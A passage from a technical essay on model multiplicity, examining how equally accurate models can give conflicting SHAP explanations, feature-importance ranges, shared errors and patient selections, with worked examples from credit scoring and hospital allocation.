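The earlier model with two inputs that always agree shows how much explanations can differ. Suppose the inputs are an applicant's income and savings, measured as distances from their averages, and the credit score is a weighted sum of the two. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, including (2, −1) and (−1, 2). An applicant one unit above average on both inputs gets a score of 1 with either pair of weights. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the input's distance from its average, so it attributes +2 to income and −1 to savings with the first pair, but −1 to income and +2 to savings with the second.

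In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) found that explanations based on Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) could be inconsistent and even contradictory across models on three risk-assessment datasets. They call this explanatory multiplicity. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite the study for cases in which models with nearly identical accuracy give the same feature opposite signs. They add that no diagnostic predicts when this will happen.

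The difference matters to people who act on an explanation. Black and colleagues explain that US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, partly so that they can improve their chances next time. An applicant who raises her savings by one unit gains 2 points under the weights (−1, 2) but loses 1 point under (2, −1). If the lender retrains the model between her two applications, advice that was right for the old model could lower her score under the new one. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) warns that periodic retraining can make such inconsistencies worse.

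Whether an explanation is arbitrary depends on the question. If a loan applicant asks why the lender's model rejected her, a faithful explanation of that model is the right answer, whatever other models would have done. An economist who asks which factors predict default needs more than an explanation of one model.

### Importance as a range

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici address the economist's problem by reporting a feature's importance as a range. If $\mathrm{MR}(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ after scrambling the feature, divided by its loss before, the range is

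$$\left[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\; \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\right]$$

The range of a feature's importance runs from the model in the Rashomon set that relies on it least to the one that relies on it most. A sample of similar models will make this range too narrow. In the credit example, if we allow only weights between 0 and 1 and take the weight on income as its importance, the full range is 0 to 1. With random starting weights that have a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, the final weight on income has a standard deviation of 0.07 around 0.5. Ten seeds would typically give a range of 0.39 to 0.61, and a thousand seeds about 0.27 to 0.73. An analyst would wrongly conclude from these samples that every good model uses both inputs.

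This error matters more when an analyst wants to show that no good model relies heavily on race, because that claim depends on the upper end of the range, which ten similar models can badly underestimate. It matters less when the analyst wants to show that a lender can do without a feature, since one accurate model that ignores the feature is enough.

Averaging models can hide underspecification. *Consistent Explanations* found that explanations of ensembles agree with one another more than explanations of single models do. In the credit example, averaging models trained from ten seeds gives an income weight with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so two such ensembles would give almost the same explanation. But a model that uses only income and one that uses only savings would still fit the data just as well.

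Marx and colleagues (2022), in *But Are You Sure?*, instead construct a set of explanations that contains, with high probability, the explanation of the true model that generated the data. Such a set has to be wide when the data can't distinguish between the candidates. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) expresses the difficulty as an identity. Let $p(o)$ be the distribution of everything we can observe, and let $q(z \mid o)$ be any proposal for how a hidden attribute or mechanism $z$ relates to it. Summing over the possible values of $z$ gives

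$$\sum_z q(z \mid o)\,p(o) = p(o)$$

because the probabilities $q(z \mid o)$ add up to 1 for each $o$. Every proposal therefore implies the same observations. If two possible true models produce the same data but have different explanations, a set that covers each with 95% probability must contain both at least 90% of the time. A preference for simple models would pick one of the two, but it wouldn't show that the choice is correct.

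### Is it the network or the tool that varies?

Explanations can also change when the network stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP can give substantially different explanations for the same person, task and trained model. So if a researcher retrains a network, runs SHAP once on each version and gets different explanations, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the networks.

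Running the tool several times on each network separates the two sources. If φ is a feature's score and $m$ is the network, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi \mid m]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\varphi \mid m)\big]$$

where the first term comes from the networks and the second from the tool. Suppose repeated runs on one network have a standard deviation of 0.03, and single runs on different networks have one of 0.05. The networks then account for a variance of 0.0025 − 0.0009 = 0.0016, or a standard deviation of 0.04. Averaging nine runs per network reduces the tool's part to 0.01 but leaves the networks' part at 0.04.

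Research on internal mechanisms needs the same separation. Madsen and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds produce different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) also reported that these feature dictionaries depend on the seed. Such experiments keep the network fixed and change only the autoencoder, so they don't show whether a retrained network would compute its answers differently. They provide a baseline for testing that. If two large dictionaries for one network share only 55% of their features, a 50% match between dictionaries for two separate networks is little evidence that the networks differ.

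Korznikov and colleagues also found that autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests, according to Madsen and colleagues. An autoencoder can therefore do well on those tests without finding the features the network uses.

### Can a mechanism be identified?

Suppose we could avoid every error of the tool and read a network's weights directly. We might still find more than one correct description of what it does. Take the task of answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both of these small networks solve it:

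$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Network $f$ counts the inputs that are 1 and subtracts 2 if both are. Network $g$ has a separate unit for each of the two cases in which the answer is 1. They agree on all four possible input pairs, so we can tell them apart by their hidden units but not by their answers.

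However, we can also describe $f$ alone in two ways. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), its first unit has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. This is the number of inputs that equal 1, but it is also the sum of "at least one" and "both". On the second description, the network computes "at least one" minus "both". The arithmetic is identical, so measuring the units more precisely won't help us choose between the two descriptions.

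Madsen and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025) for the general point that explanations computed after training don't uniquely identify what they are supposed to measure. How serious this is depends on how the explanations are used. Both descriptions of $f$ correctly predict what happens if someone switches off a unit. The ambiguity matters for the claim that the network contains the concept "at least one", because the description based on a count explains the same weights without that concept.

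### When agreement is a shared error

People often treat agreement between models as a sign that the answer is right, which works if the models make independent mistakes. Suppose ten models choose between two labels, and each is wrong on 10% of inputs. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, all ten rely on the same misleading feature and are wrong on the same 5% of inputs, and each independently gets about 5.3% of the remaining inputs wrong.

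| | Independent errors | Shared misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 10% |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 18% | 9.5% |
| Inputs on which all ten agree | 35% | 60% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | about 1 in 3.5 billion | 8.3% |

With the shared feature, a unanimous answer is hardly more reliable than a single model's answer. The correlation between two models' errors is 0.47, so averaging ten such models reduces variance as much as averaging $10 / (1 + 9 \times 0.47)$, or about 1.9, independent ones.

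The models with the shared feature disagree almost as often as each of them errs, as Jiang and colleagues found for retrained networks. They attributed this to calibration, but these ten models are badly calibrated. The models are overconfident on the 5% of inputs where all of them fail and underconfident on the rest, and the two deviations nearly cancel in the average. A match between disagreement and error therefore doesn't show that unanimous answers are reliable.

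McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT come close to this example. If the copies gave the same wrong label whenever all of them were wrong, 7.5% of their unanimous answers were wrong, about half the error rate of a single copy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models pretrained separately also shared errors.

A user can use labelled data to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong, but that rate may differ on other data. Every copy of BERT did badly on passive sentences, so their agreement there would have been a sign of a shared shortcut.

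### The case for choosing, and its abuse

If many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them for other reasons. Black and colleagues point out that a lender could prefer a model that relies on features people can change, so that rejected applicants can improve their chances. American law may even require lenders to search for alternative models, because under the disparate impact doctrine a lender can be liable for using a model with unequal effects if an equally accurate one would have reduced them.

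But the model that looks best in a large collection may do so by luck. Suppose a lender has 100 models, each of which approves men 5 percentage points more often than women, and measures each gap with a standard error of 2 points. If the measurement errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about zero, and the lender will choose a model that looks fair but still has a 5-point gap. Models tested on the same applicants share some of the error, which makes the effect smaller. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Allocation Multiplicity* that a model chosen for being less discriminatory may turn out to be more discriminatory in use. Retesting the chosen model on new applicants would reveal this.

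Deliberate abuse is harder to detect. Black and colleagues warn that a developer could keep discriminatory predictions and look for a model that makes them using harmless-looking features. The explanation of that model would be faithful, but applicants would still get the same discriminatory predictions. An auditor therefore has to examine the predictions as well as the reasons given for them. It would also help if developers had to state their selection criterion before the search and report how many models they tried.

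### Different models, same patients

Black and colleagues also hope that variety between models will keep people from being rejected everywhere. If several lenders train their own models, an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another. Jain and colleagues tested a similar idea in a simulated hospital programme, using semi-synthetic patient records. In one setting, the programme has 250 places for 1,000 patients, of whom 32% qualify because they will have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. The hospital gives the places to the patients with the highest predicted probability of qualifying.

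The study collected models in four ways and kept those whose validation loss was within 0.01 of the best. The last column shows how often a patient gets the same outcome under two randomly drawn selections.

| Source of variety | Good models | Distinct selections of patients | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different subsets of features | 1,674 | 502 | 95% |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 997 | 97% |
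| Reshuffled data order | 959 | 75 | 99% |
| Perturbed weights | 999 | 54 | 99% |

Almost a thousand networks trained on reshuffled data produced only 75 different lists of patients. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the qualified patients got no place under any model. About 88% of the places in each selection went to qualified patients, so a single selection left out about 32% of them. At the upper end of the range, nearly every qualified patient whom one model left out was also left out by all the others.

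These results don't directly measure retraining with another seed, because the "reshuffled" networks are snapshots from successive passes through the data. Jain and colleagues use these snapshots in place of separate runs to save compute, but Fort and colleagues found that snapshots of one run are much more alike than networks from separate runs.

Jain and colleagues compare the models with all selections that would give equally many places to qualified patients. Two random selections from this set treat a patient the same way only 80% of the time. But this benchmark relies on hindsight, because it treats all qualified patients as interchangeable when the hospital doesn't yet know who will qualify. No model could produce most of these selections from the available records except by chance. The gap between 80% and 95% or more therefore shows what better information might make possible, and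 at most part of it reflects good models that the four methods missed.

The same caution applies to their fairness result. In each method's fairest selection, the Black patients had 1.12 to 1.19 times as many chronic illnesses as the White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Selecting patients with knowledge of their actual illnesses lowered the ratio to 0.86.

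A lottery was a simple alternative to collecting models. The hospital uses one model, gives three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and fills the rest by lottery from the next 125 patients, with better odds for higher predictions. Two draws gave a patient the same outcome 94% of the time, slightly less often than any of the four collections of models. The share of places that went to qualified patients fell by less than one percentage point. Jain and colleagues write that the lottery beat all four methods on every fairness measure, but in their detailed results some methods did better when 55% of the patients qualified.

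### Fixing the vocabulary before training

Instead of choosing among finished models, a developer can restrict which models training can produce. Madsen and colleagues do this with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They first labelled its training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient clipping". They then added a module that makes the score $\ell_y$ of each possible word $y$ (strictly, a word or part of a word) a sum of contributions:

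$$\ell_y = \sum_c \varphi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\varphi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is what the concepts leave unexplained. The model calculates its output from this sum, so estimating the contributions doesn't require a separate tool, which would add its own variation. Madsen and colleagues argue that this design also constrains the Rashomon set, because every training run has to use the same list of concepts.

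After instruction training, concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions. But this figure includes "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without human labels, so the share from concepts with readable names is smaller. A language model rated how well the words promoted by each named concept match its description, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

It is hard to determine how much the concept module reduces accuracy. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five other models. These models also differ in data and training method, so the gap can't be attributed to the concept module. Madsen and colleagues have better evidence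 from smaller models that they trained with and without the module. They found no penalty that grew with scale over a thousandfold range of computation.

None of these measures compares the explanations of two separately trained models. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a shared vocabulary won't make those explanations agree. All their models used the same list of concepts and a linear last layer, yet the models trained to differ had a SHAP similarity of only 0.11. In the credit example, the weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also give different explanations, although both are exact sums over the same two named inputs. A fixed vocabulary makes such conflicts easy to see. To make the explanations agree, the developer would also have to constrain the weights, and nothing in the data favors one pair over the other.
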